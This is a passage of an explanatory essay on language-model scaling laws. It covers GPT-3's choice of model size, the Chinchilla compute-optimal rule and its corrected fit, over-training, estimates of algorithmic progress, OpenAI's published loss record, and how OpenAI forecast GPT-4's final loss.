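The assumption of one half favors OpenAI. The study's formula gives a critical batch size of about 13 million tokens for a run this large, four times the batch size GPT-3 used. If that is right, little of the compute was wasted, C_min was about 80% of the total, and the recommended model is even larger.

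| | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as built | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| 2020 formulas, C_min half of the total | 310 billion | 150 billion | 0.5 |
| 2020 formulas, C_min 80% of the total | 440 billion | 120 billion | 0.3 |

According to the study, this departure would raise the loss only slightly. Under the first assumption, a model of 175 billion parameters needs about 23% more compute than one of 310 billion to reach the same loss. With the same compute budget, the smaller model's loss would be about 0.01 nats higher, or about 0.03 under the second assumption. These differences are comparable to the random variation between the study's runs. A planner who trusted the formulas could therefore choose the smaller model for practical reasons.

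There were good practical reasons to want a model smaller than 310 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues list the expense and inconvenience of running a model as large as GPT-3 among its limitations, and a larger model would have made both worse. They explain GPT-3's shape and batch size, but the reasons for choosing 175 billion parameters are less clear.

The study also had two conflicting rules for how much text to use. Besides the allocation rule, it had a rule for the amount that keeps a model from overfitting, which means learning the particulars of its training text at the expense of new text. The overfitting rule assumes training almost to convergence, and it gives about a trillion tokens for a model with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI used 300 billion, more than the allocation rule gives but less than the overfitting rule does. Later researchers concluded that even this was far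 too little text for a model of GPT-3's size, so OpenAI was right to use more than the allocation rule gave.

Kaplan and colleagues expected at least one of their laws to fail by about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of minimum compute. GPT-3's total compute was within a factor of three of that figure. Because the study's estimate was uncertain by a factor of ten, GPT-3 could already have been past the point of failure. A cautious reader of the study in early 2020 could have trusted the line for most of the distance to GPT-3, but had less reason to trust the last part.

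### What the loss curve showed

Brown and colleagues plotted loss against compute for the eight models and six much smaller ones, the smallest with about 100,000 parameters. The lowest loss that any model reached at each level of compute followed a power law, and over two more orders of magnitude the team saw "only a slight (if any) departure" from it. Elsewhere in the paper they concede that the curve may bend slightly.

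GPT-3 was a real test of Continuation because it used about 260 times as much compute as the scaling study's largest standard run, which had taken about 14 petaflop/s-days. It also used a different mix of text and a modified architecture. Many things could have pushed the losses well off the line.

The plot is weaker evidence at the top end than it looks, because all the points beyond 268 petaflop/s-days, where the second-largest model finished training, come from one run. Those points span a factor of nearly 14 in compute. The run shows that the loss stayed near the line, which supports the forecast of loss. It gives much less support to the rule for choosing a size, because without a model of 100 or 300 billion parameters for comparison, it can't show that 175 billion was the best size for the money.

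A slight bend is also hard to interpret. It may have been the first sign of the irreducible loss, but a poorly chosen learning rate or an unsuitable model size could also lift the last points a little above the line. The cause matters for the next budget because a larger run will gain less than the power law predicts if the bend comes from the irreducible loss, whereas better tuning can correct bad settings.

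The plot is also weaker evidence than a dated forecast would be. Kaplan and colleagues had published their exponents in January 2020, so the general shape of the prediction was already public. But the loss also depends on the text, and GPT-3 used different text from theirs. The comparison with the predicted curve appeared only after the run was over. OpenAI later made a stricter test with GPT-4.

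The improvement also held on text outside the training mix. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection that predates the modern internet, and measured a perplexity of 20.5. The previous best for a model not trained on that collection was 35.8. This is a drop of about 0.56 nats of loss, so GPT-3 had learned more than patterns specific to its own training data.

The Penn Treebank became the team's main test of this kind because they had to drop several others, which turned out to lie almost entirely within the training data. OpenAI had tried to remove passages that overlapped with its test sets, but a bug made the filter miss some, especially in long documents such as books. Retraining would have fixed the problem, but Brown and colleagues say the cost made it infeasible. The error did little harm to most of the results, but it illustrates the risk described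 under Execution, because the team discovered it too late to start again.

### Whether the curves drove the decision

The best evidence that OpenAI used the curves is the contributions statement in the GPT-3 paper. It credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the scaling study, with having "initially predicted that a giant language model should show continued gains" and with using scaling laws to help guide decisions about model size and the amount of data. The people involved wrote this in 2020, when the work was recent and few outsiders yet cared who deserved the credit.

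The statement shows that the curves influenced the design, but it is weaker evidence of why OpenAI decided to build a giant model at all, because the project had other supporters. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, appears in the same list as "an early advocate for scaling" models of this type. Models were also growing quickly elsewhere. The paper lists sizes rising from 100 million parameters through 1.5 billion and 8 billion to 17 billion, the size of the largest comparable model before GPT-3. Someone would probably have trained a larger one in 2020 without any scaling law. The curves could more plausibly explain why OpenAI made GPT-3 ten times the size of the previous largest model and trained it on so little text.

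In most of his accounts, Dario Amodei, who designed and led the GPT-3 research and now runs Anthropic, dates his belief in scaling to before the 2020 study. Big Technology (2025), in a profile based on more than two dozen interviews, reports that he saw "very smooth trends" while working on speech recognition at Baidu, which he joined in late 2014. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, he said that in 2017 he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which was not specifically about language models. He recalled that the first GPT had just come out, but OpenAI released it in 2018, so the date may be slightly off.

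*Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023) comes closest to answering the question. In it, investor Anjney Midha asked Amodei what in OpenAI's scaling-law experiments had given him so much confidence. Amodei replied, "For me, the moment was actually GPT-2 in 2019." Given five examples of English sentences with French translations, GPT-2 would try to translate a sixth. The translations were terrible, but the model had recognized the task from the examples without having been trained to do so. Amodei saw no reason why such patterns would stop as models grew. By this account, his confidence came from a demonstration of a new ability rather than from a loss curve.

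Amodei gave the curves a larger role in 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said that he and his colleagues had measured the trends when models cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and had forecast that they would continue at $100 million and beyond. He added that OpenAI's leaders generally accepted the idea, while many people inside and outside the company did not. This is almost the full scaling-law argument, and it comes from the person who ran the project. But he was speaking about five years later, as the head of a company that raises money to train ever larger models, and he may have remembered the forecast as tidier than it was.

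The accounts are compatible. A researcher can believe in scaling because of what he saw at Baidu, become more confident after GPT-2, and then use fitted curves to choose a model size and persuade colleagues. If that is what happened, he already believed in scaling, and the curves provided numbers that a team could use for planning.

Big Technology reports that Amodei received 50–60% of OpenAI's compute for GPT-3 and that the project cost tens of millions of dollars, but it does not name a source for either figure. The reported cost is well above the several million dollars that Ganguli and colleagues cite for GPT-3. The higher figure may also include staff, failed experiments and smaller models, but the seven smaller models in the GPT-3 paper used too little compute to account for the gap by themselves.

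The share of compute may be more useful for understanding the decision than the cost. Giving one project half of a company's computers takes them away from other research, and a loss curve doesn't show what that research would have achieved, so OpenAI's leaders had to judge that for themselves.

It is harder to tell whether the curves influenced outside investment. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, before the scaling study was published, and the team trained GPT-3 on part of a Microsoft cluster. The published paper therefore can't have been a reason for the investment, but unpublished results could have been, since OpenAI's researchers must have had many of their measurements before January 2020. Amodei's remark that OpenAI's leaders were on board is about opinion inside the company, so it doesn't help establish what OpenAI showed Microsoft.

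A later case shows that investors may not need a curve. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the first to invest in Anthropic, which Amodei and others from OpenAI founded soon after GPT-3. The founders already had the scaling laws and GPT-3's results, yet Schmidt told Big Technology that with an investment like that "you have essentially no data" and have to decide on the basis of the people. Jack Clark, another founder, remembered the period differently. He said "We've done scaling laws" and that those inside could see the path to good models. The curves seem to have convinced the researchers more than they convinced Schmidt.

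Training GPT-3 was also a less obvious bet in 2020 than it looks now. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) quotes critics who had seen a test score rise by only 1.5% when model size doubled and had concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". The paper's NeurIPS reviewers were still divided after seeing GPT-3's results. One called the model's ability to perform tasks without task-specific training "unforeseen". Another found the improvements unsurprising, given the extra data, parameters and compute, and asked what the work added scientifically. A third pointed out that only a few major players could reproduce it.

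Amodei was also surprised by GPT-3. He told Midha that he was struck most by its ability to write simple Python programs, although he estimated that Python made up at most 1% of its training text and nobody had made a special effort to include it. He took this as a sign that models would become very good at reasoning if OpenAI kept scaling them. A curve of loss against compute had helped to set the model's size, but it did not predict the programming ability that did most to convince Amodei, who led the project, to continue.

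## How changes in training method move the curve

GPT-3's loss was close to the line through OpenAI's smaller models, but those models had used much the same training recipe, with 300 billion tokens of text whatever the model's size. A scaling curve can be used to forecast what one recipe will produce with more compute, but not whether another recipe would have produced a better model for the same money. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, showed that dividing the same compute differently between model size and training text would have produced a better model.

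### The Chinchilla experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), returned to the question of how large a model to train with a fixed amount of compute, and on how much text. They trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and worked out the answer in three ways:

1. They trained models of several fixed sizes for different lengths of time, and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
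2. They fixed the compute and trained models of many sizes, each on as much text as the budget allowed. Loss plotted against size then forms a U, because the smallest models can't make full use of the text and the largest see too little of it. The bottom of the U is the best size for that budget.
3. They fitted a formula to the final losses of all the runs.

The formula was

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

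Here L is the loss and E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Rosenfeld and colleagues had used the same form in 2019.

Compute is about 6ND, so a fixed budget fixes the product of N and D. A larger model then lowers the second term and raises the third. The loss is lowest where a small change in size moves the two terms by equal and opposite amounts:

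αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The best N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, so model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate.

All three methods gave exponents close to one half, so a laboratory with ten times the compute should train a model about 3.2 times as large on about 3.2 times as much text. The 2020 rule had put most of the increase into the model. At the scale DeepMind cared about, the first two methods gave an optimal ratio of around 20 tokens per parameter, compared with the 1.7 used for GPT-3.

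DeepMind could test this directly because it had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. It used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, it averaged 67.5%, over seven percentage points more than Gopher.

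This comparison is better evidence than any of the three fits, because both models were at the frontier of their time and the team had used the small runs to choose Chinchilla's size. But comparing two models can show only that 70 billion parameters was a better choice than 280 billion, not that it was the best. The compute budgets were also only roughly equal, since 6ND gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla.

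### Why the 2020 rule was wrong

Both teams trained Transformers to predict text, but the 2020 study found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues found roughly C^0.5. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate explained the difference. In the 2020 study it fell gradually over 250,000 updates, so a model measured partway through still had a high learning rate. Its loss was therefore higher than that of a run planned to end there, which made short runs look worse than they needed to.

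Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result, then corrected its method piece by piece until they arrived at Chinchilla's. They found that lowering the learning rate during training mattered little, and that the gap between the two results came from three other choices in the 2020 study. It left out the compute used by the model's last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every vocabulary entry. It also used too long a warm-up for small models and did not adjust settings such as the batch size to the scale of the run.

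The learning rate warmed up over the first 3,000 updates, which used 1.6 billion tokens at 524,288 tokens per update. A model with 20 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, needs only 400 million tokens, so it would finish training with the learning rate a quarter of the way up. Runs with few updates therefore did badly, and at small budgets an even smaller model trained for longer seemed the better choice. The warm-up hardly mattered at large budgets. The estimated best model size was therefore too low for small budgets and about right for large ones, which made the line relating size to budget too steep.

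Pearce and Song focused on the 2020 study's decision to exclude embeddings from its parameter counts. From a model with 2 layers and a width of 128 to one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the non-embedding count grows about 3,750 times, but the count with the vocabulary table grows only about 230 times. A plot of non-embedding size against compute therefore rises too steeply for small models, and most of OpenAI's models were small. This explanation overlaps with Porian and colleagues' because the last layer uses the vocabulary table, so leaving out the table's parameters also leaves out that layer's compute.

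Each of these problems distorted the results smoothly with scale, so the points still lay close to a straight line, but with the wrong slope. A planner who checked only how well the line fitted would have missed the error.

The Chinchilla rule has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in several ways and confirmed its guidance. But the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter also depends on the training recipe. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) cites a study that also found that model size and training data should grow roughly in proportion, but with fewer tokens per parameter for higher-quality text.

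### The corrected fit

Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research institute Epoch AI, also found a mistake in the formula itself. They did not have DeepMind's raw results, so they reconstructed them from a chart in the published paper. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its dot, and its loss from the dot's colour, to within about 0.01 nats. They then fitted the same formula to 240 of these points.

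| | E | A | α | B | β | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | about 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.3478 | 2,085.4 | 0.3658 | about 20 |

The last column shows the recommendation that follows from each set of constants. The original set contradicted DeepMind's other two methods and the ratio of 20 that DeepMind had used for Chinchilla. The main cause was that the fitting program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, and the resulting small values made it stop before it had found the best constants. One of Hoffmann's lead co-authors confirmed this. The team had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper's main text, which changes the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

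Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the exponent for model size lay between 0.454 and 0.455, a range so narrow that it was a warning sign. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate the exponent at 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018.

The corrected estimate of the irreducible loss may matter most to someone deciding whether to spend more. The original constants, unrounded, put Chinchilla 0.23 nats above the irreducible loss, and the corrected ones put it 0.16 above. This gap is the most that extra compute could reduce the loss with the same training method and text. A better fit to the same experiments cut the estimated gap by almost a third.

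### What GPT-3's division of compute cost

The corrected formula gives a rough estimate of how much GPT-3's poor split between model size and training data raised its loss. The formula's constants are specific to DeepMind's text and models, so the losses below are not GPT-3's real ones, but the comparison between rows is informative.

| | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss from the formula |
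|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as built | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10^23 | 2.009 |
| Best split of the same compute | 53 billion | 990 billion | 3.15 × 10^23 | 1.992 |
| Cheapest way to the same loss | 41 billion | 780 billion | 1.9 × 10^23 | 2.009 |

The better split of compute between model size and training data would have lowered GPT-3's loss by less than 0.02 nats. Loss changes slowly around the best model size, so even a model more than three times too large has a loss close to the trend line. This helps explain how OpenAI could forecast GPT-3's loss accurately even though it divided its compute poorly.

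The inefficiency looks larger when measured in compute. A smaller model trained on more text would have reached the same loss with about 40% less compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-3. That model would have had less than a quarter of GPT-3's parameters. Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, so GPT-3 used over four times as much compute as necessary for every token it processed for a user. This excess recurred with every request, whereas the excess in training occurred only once.

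The formula gives a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla scored over seven points higher on MMLU, even though a difference of 0.026 nats would look small on a plot.

The formula may underestimate the loss of models trained on very little text for their size. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their fit, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some models in that group had losses up to 70% higher than others with similar compute, for unclear reasons. Applied to GPT-3's budget, the 2020 formulas would have given between 0.3 and 0.5 tokens per parameter. The five runs were tiny, though, so they may be a poor guide to a model of GPT-3's size.

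### Why developers train past the optimum

The Chinchilla rule minimizes the compute needed to train a model to a given loss, but leaves out the compute needed to run it afterwards. Both matter to a company with many users. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, say it is common to over-train smaller models, or train them on more text than is compute-optimal.

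The corrected formula shows why this can reduce total compute. The 53-billion-parameter model in the table is trained on 990 billion tokens. A model half its size can reach the same loss if it is trained on about 2.5 trillion tokens. That takes 26% more training compute, or an extra 0.8 × 10^23 FLOP, but saves about 53 billion operations on each token the model later processes or generates. After roughly 1.5 trillion tokens of use, the savings exceed the extra training compute.

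Over-training would be risky if nobody could forecast its results. Gadre and colleagues examined this with 104 models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three collections of web text. They wrote M for the number of tokens per parameter. Since D is then MN and C is 6MN², both N and D can be expressed through C and M. If α and β are equal, the Chinchilla formula becomes

L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^−η) · C^−η

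where η is half of α, and a and b are constants. M appears only inside the brackets. Changing the ratio of text to parameters therefore raises or lowers the curve but leaves the exponent of C alone. On logarithmic axes, the reducible part of the loss (the part above the floor) should form parallel lines, one for each value of M. The measured losses did so, for ratios from 20 to 640.

Gadre and colleagues then used small runs, totaling 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, to successfully predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens. This larger run had 32 times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters and used 300 times as much compute as the small runs combined. They did not retune settings such as batch size for each ratio, so the method also takes fairly little compute to apply. But even the large run used only about a fortieth of GPT-3's compute.

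Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that frontier models are up to 100 times over-trained relative to Chinchilla's rule. They mention the figure in passing and do not show how they got it. They say developers over-train because a smaller model saves compute, both when customers use it and during reinforcement learning, when it has to generate many practice answers.

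With compute fixed, increasing tokens per parameter a hundredfold means training a model a tenth of the optimal size on ten times as much text. At GPT-3's budget, the corrected formula gives a penalty of about 0.06 nats, if it holds that far outside its range. A laboratory that justifies its budget with a compute-optimal curve and then over-trains this much is deliberately building a model with a higher loss than the curve predicts.

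### Better methods as a rival to more compute

Chinchilla performed better than an earlier model trained with the same compute because it was smaller and trained on more text. Researchers have also improved model design, the optimiser and, above all, the training text. They usually express such gains as algorithmic progress, the rate at which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls. A training method that needs half the compute at every level of performance moves the whole curve to the left by a factor of two.

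The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a set level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency per year. Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues put it at around threefold.

These are different kinds of estimate, so although they could all be right, they don't confirm one another as three measurements of the same quantity would. Amodei presents his as a guess. Gundlach and colleagues worked from falling prices, using open models to limit the effects of competition and then dividing out the fall in hardware prices. Epoch AI estimated training compute.

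Patel and Han ran a more direct test. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two using up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because they could not compare loss across different training texts. At the largest scale, the improvement in text had the same effect as using 12 times the compute, and the improvement in model recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent.

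If these gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, well below the other estimates. One reason may be that Patel and Han could test only public methods. Another may be the size of their models. They argue that better architectures mainly helped by making large training runs possible, because they prevented instabilities and memory shortages that never occur in small runs. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP does not measure that benefit. However, they suspect that careful filtering of text helps small models more than large ones, in which case their figure for data is too high for a frontier run.

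A change in training method that saves half the compute in small runs may save a larger or smaller share in a large one, which makes large runs harder to plan. A single comparison at small scale can't show how the saving changes with size, so the laboratory has to compare the two methods at several sizes.

### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the losses of the company's pretrained models since GPT-3.5, giving outsiders a rare look at the combined effect of all these changes. He hoped to encourage shared safety measures across the industry, and acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood.

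OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out text, taken from its own codebase. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists some of the values. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, GPT-4.5 had 0.876, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in late 2026, had 0.761. An unreleased model from November reached 0.732. These numbers can't be compared with the losses of around 2 nats in the formulas above, because they come from different text. From GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, the typical probability the model gave the correct next token rose from about 40% to 47%.

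Most of that improvement happened within a year. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the losses of the 13 published models by date in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. At the old rate, the drop from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken six and a half years.

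The exact ratio deserves little weight. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary, gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times, depending on how the trend is fitted. Some also doubt the measurements. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If tokens became longer on average, each would be harder to predict, which could have hidden some real progress. But the change came well before 2026, so it can't by itself explain the sharp fall that year. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the plot might be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out text was a small sample.

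The choice of text is another reason for caution. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) mentions the share of code in the training mix among the unglamorous things developers keep adjusting. A model trained on more code will predict OpenAI's codebase better, so its loss on this test could fall without an equal improvement on other text.

METR's first puzzle was that broad measures of ability showed no such break. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, which both combine results from many benchmarks, did not speed up at that point. In a note that Techkoll summarizes, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning before an answer. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. If OpenAI had relied more on it before 2026 and more on pretraining afterwards,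 the indices could have climbed steadily across the break. METR calls this a possible explanation for the mismatch, but it doesn't explain why the loss fell.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, gives a simpler explanation of the fall. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In March 2026, right at the bend, OpenAI finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition. Once it had solved the problems, OpenAI could apply all the accumulated improvements together and use the computing power already available for them. On this view, the steep line reflects a company catching up and shouldn't be extrapolated.

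gw offers this only as the default explanation that others have to beat, and it fits the record well. According to Mowshowitz, the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Anthropic's loss, which had kept falling through those years, also sped up in 2026 but less clearly. If the whole field had found much better methods at once, one would expect a similar bend at both companies. The smaller speed-up at Anthropic does suggest that catching up isn't the full story.

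The record has a more basic gap as evidence about budgets, because its horizontal axis shows dates rather than compute, so it isn't a scaling curve. Raschka takes it as evidence that pretraining has not reached a plateau, which seems right, but says he would still love to see the same plot against training FLOP. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall came from bigger runs and how much from better methods. The difference matters for budgets because a developer has to pay for the extra compute in each bigger run, while a better method also lowers the cost of every later run.

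### Spending now or waiting

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, who co-led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief architect, said that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, according to 机器之心. He said that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many had used far less.

That is still about 320 times the compute used to train GPT-3, and by the corrected Chinchilla formula it is enough to train a trillion-parameter model on 16 trillion tokens. The statement is also limited as evidence. It gives an upper limit, not a measurement, it covers most models but not all, and Anthropic made it while arguing that compute is a poor proxy for capability. However, Anthropic wants lawmakers to lower the 10^26 threshold at which some safety laws apply, so it had little to gain by understating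 its figures.

In the same report, Kaplan goes further and concludes that algorithmic progress has come to dominate gains in capability. The available estimates don't settle this. At Epoch AI's rate, methods would become about 500 times as efficient over the six years from GPT-3 to late 2026, which is more than the increase in compute up to McCandlish's ceiling. Patel and Han measured a 44-fold gain over a similar period, which would make compute the larger factor. Much depends on whether they missed the most valuable improvements by using small models.

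Fast progress in methods weakens the case for a large run today, because the same result will be cheaper later. Instead of using ten times its present compute, a laboratory could wait for better methods and match the result without spending more on the run. The wait would be 27 months at Epoch AI's rate, 20 months at Amodei's, and more than three and a half years at the rate from Patel and Han's experiment.

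Whether a laboratory should train now or wait depends on how much it values having the model sooner. Suppose a run would cost $300 million today. If the compute it needs halves every eight months and the price of compute stays the same, a month's delay saves about 8%, or $25 million. The laboratory should wait if having the model a month earlier is worth less than that; otherwise it should train now. Each further month of delay saves less as the cost falls, so waiting eventually stops being worthwhile. None of the quantities in this comparison can be read from a scaling curve, which doesn't account for time or competitors.

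In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. At Epoch AI's estimated rate, six weeks of progress in training methods would reduce the compute needed for a given result by about 11%. That saving would offset part of the cost of the delay.

Delaying a large run to wait for better training methods only helps if the methods improve in the meantime, and improving them also takes compute. Researchers have to test their ideas in training runs, most of which lead nowhere. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the rate of progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, with the same staff, doubling the compute for experiments speeds up progress by 37%, and halving it slows progress by 27%. The exponents are assumptions, but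 it is hard to dispute that more compute speeds up progress. A laboratory that postponed its large run and gave up the computers would therefore slow the progress it was waiting for. Kaplan similarly calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, even though single runs no longer need to be enormous.

This changes what a large computing budget is for. The 2020 argument used a curve from small runs to justify one big run. If McCandlish and Kaplan are right, more of the money now goes to the small runs, along with synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A curve is very useful for showing whether a new training recipe beats the old one, but it can't be used to forecast how many experiments it will take to find the next good recipe.

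Better methods also reduce the gain from the next increase in compute. A recipe ten times as efficient moves a laboratory as far along the curve as ten times the compute would have. From there, each further tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by fewer nats, unless the new recipe also lowers the floor. Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, partly through the work of AI itself, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). If he is right, a model that a laboratory trains at great expense at the end of 2026 could be much cheaper to match within a year or so, and the laboratory would have to earn back the cost before then.

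## How OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss

OpenAI recorded a forecast of GPT-4's final loss before the training run ended. It published the outcome with the model in March 2023, in a short section of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* called "Predictable Scaling". The forecast is probably the best known of its kind, but it covered less than its reputation suggests.

OpenAI explained in its launch announcement that extensive tuning of the model isn't feasible for a training run of GPT-4's size. The company therefore built training infrastructure and optimisation methods meant to behave predictably at every scale. Forecasting GPT-4's loss was a way to check that they did.

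### The formula, the small runs and the test text

OpenAI fitted this curve to its small models:

L(C) = aC^b + c

In the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, L is the loss and C is the training compute. The constant c is the irreducible loss, and aC^b, with b negative, is the part that more compute can reduce. The formula's form comes from a 2020 study by Henighan and colleagues. OpenAI's chart gives compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so C is 1 for GPT-4 and the forecast is a + c.

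Leaving out c causes a larger error the further the curve is extrapolated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.5 bits, b is −0.1 and c is 0.7 bits (a bit is 0.69 nats). The loss is then 2.69 bits at a millionth of the large run's compute, 1.96 at a ten-thousandth and 1.20 for the large run itself. A power law without c, fitted to the first two points, predicts 1.03 for the large run, which is 0.17 bits too low. That error is larger than the 0.10 bits by which another tenfold increase in compute would reduce the loss.

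The same error occurs with real models. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), a power law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low for a 12-billion-parameter model. Adding a floor cut the average prediction error on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, from 22% to 5.9% for one version of the models and to 10% for another. But the floor is a third unknown, and a higher floor with a steeper slope can fit the small runs almost as well. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) therefore treats uncertainty about the floor as tied to uncertainty about the slope. Using small runs that span a wide range of compute helps to separate the two. OpenAI's chart starts at a ten-billionth of GPT-4's compute, so its small runs could span about six orders of magnitude.

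The small models used the same methodology as GPT-4 and at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4*, an outsider's essay, cites Epoch AI's estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. By that estimate, the largest small run used about 25 petaflop/s-days, slightly less than the 1.3-billion-parameter model in the GPT-3 series. OpenAI could have trained dozens of such models with less than 1% of the main run's compute.

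OpenAI measured the loss on its own codebase. Overlap between training and test text had forced the GPT-3 team to drop several of its tests, and private code largely avoids that problem because it isn't on the web. OpenAI's researchers still preferred the codebase as test text two years later. *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated quotations from the company's podcast about that model, quotes one of them calling it their best held-out text and adding, "we joke that a model is its monorepo loss". (A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.) The forecast covers only one company's programs, so it doesn't show that OpenAI could have predicted GPT-4's loss on contracts or medical notes equally well.

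### When OpenAI made the forecast

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run started, without using any partial results from it. In the launch announcement, the company wrote that it had predicted the loss "in advance". The prediction came before the final result but after the decision to train, so the published forecast cannot by itself have been the reason to begin. It could still have informed a decision to stop, because most of the compute had not yet been used, but OpenAI described the forecast's purpose as verifying the infrastructure.

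By the time OpenAI recorded its forecast for GPT-4, it had also committed much of the money, and the supercomputer already existed. Over the two years before GPT-4's release, OpenAI rebuilt its training software and designed the supercomputer with Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. About a year before the release, it trained GPT-3.5 as a first "test run" of the system and fixed some bugs that the run exposed.

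The evidence for earlier internal forecasts is indirect. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's coding ability, using only information available before training began. It could have forecast the loss then too, and it would be a little surprising if nobody there had done so. Amodei's recollection that he and his colleagues expected the trends to hold at $100 million and beyond also suggests that someone made such a forecast. However, OpenAI called GPT-4 its first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict ahead of time, so either its earlier forecasts had been wrong or it had not made any precise enough to test. OpenAI has not published a dated forecast from before the GPT-4 run, so the claim that anyone paid for the run because of a scaling curve remains a guess.

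The forecast tested Fit, Continuation and Execution together. If GPT-4's loss had landed well above the curve, OpenAI could not have told immediately whether the curve had bent or its engineers had made a mistake. The loss landed close to the curve, which made both problems less likely, unless two errors happened to cancel.

### Why settings have to carry over from small models

The forecast could work only if GPT-4's hyperparameters were about as good for its size as the small models' hyperparameters were for theirs. Hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate, which is usually the most important one.

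*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022), from a team centred at Microsoft, showed why the best learning rate normally changes with a model's width. Its simplest example is a network with one input, n hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit has one incoming and one outgoing parameter. A training update moves each partly in the direction of the other, so the new output contains the sum of n squares. Squares are never negative, so they don't cancel, and the sum grows in proportion to n. At the same learning rate, doubling the width therefore roughly doubles how much one update changes the output.

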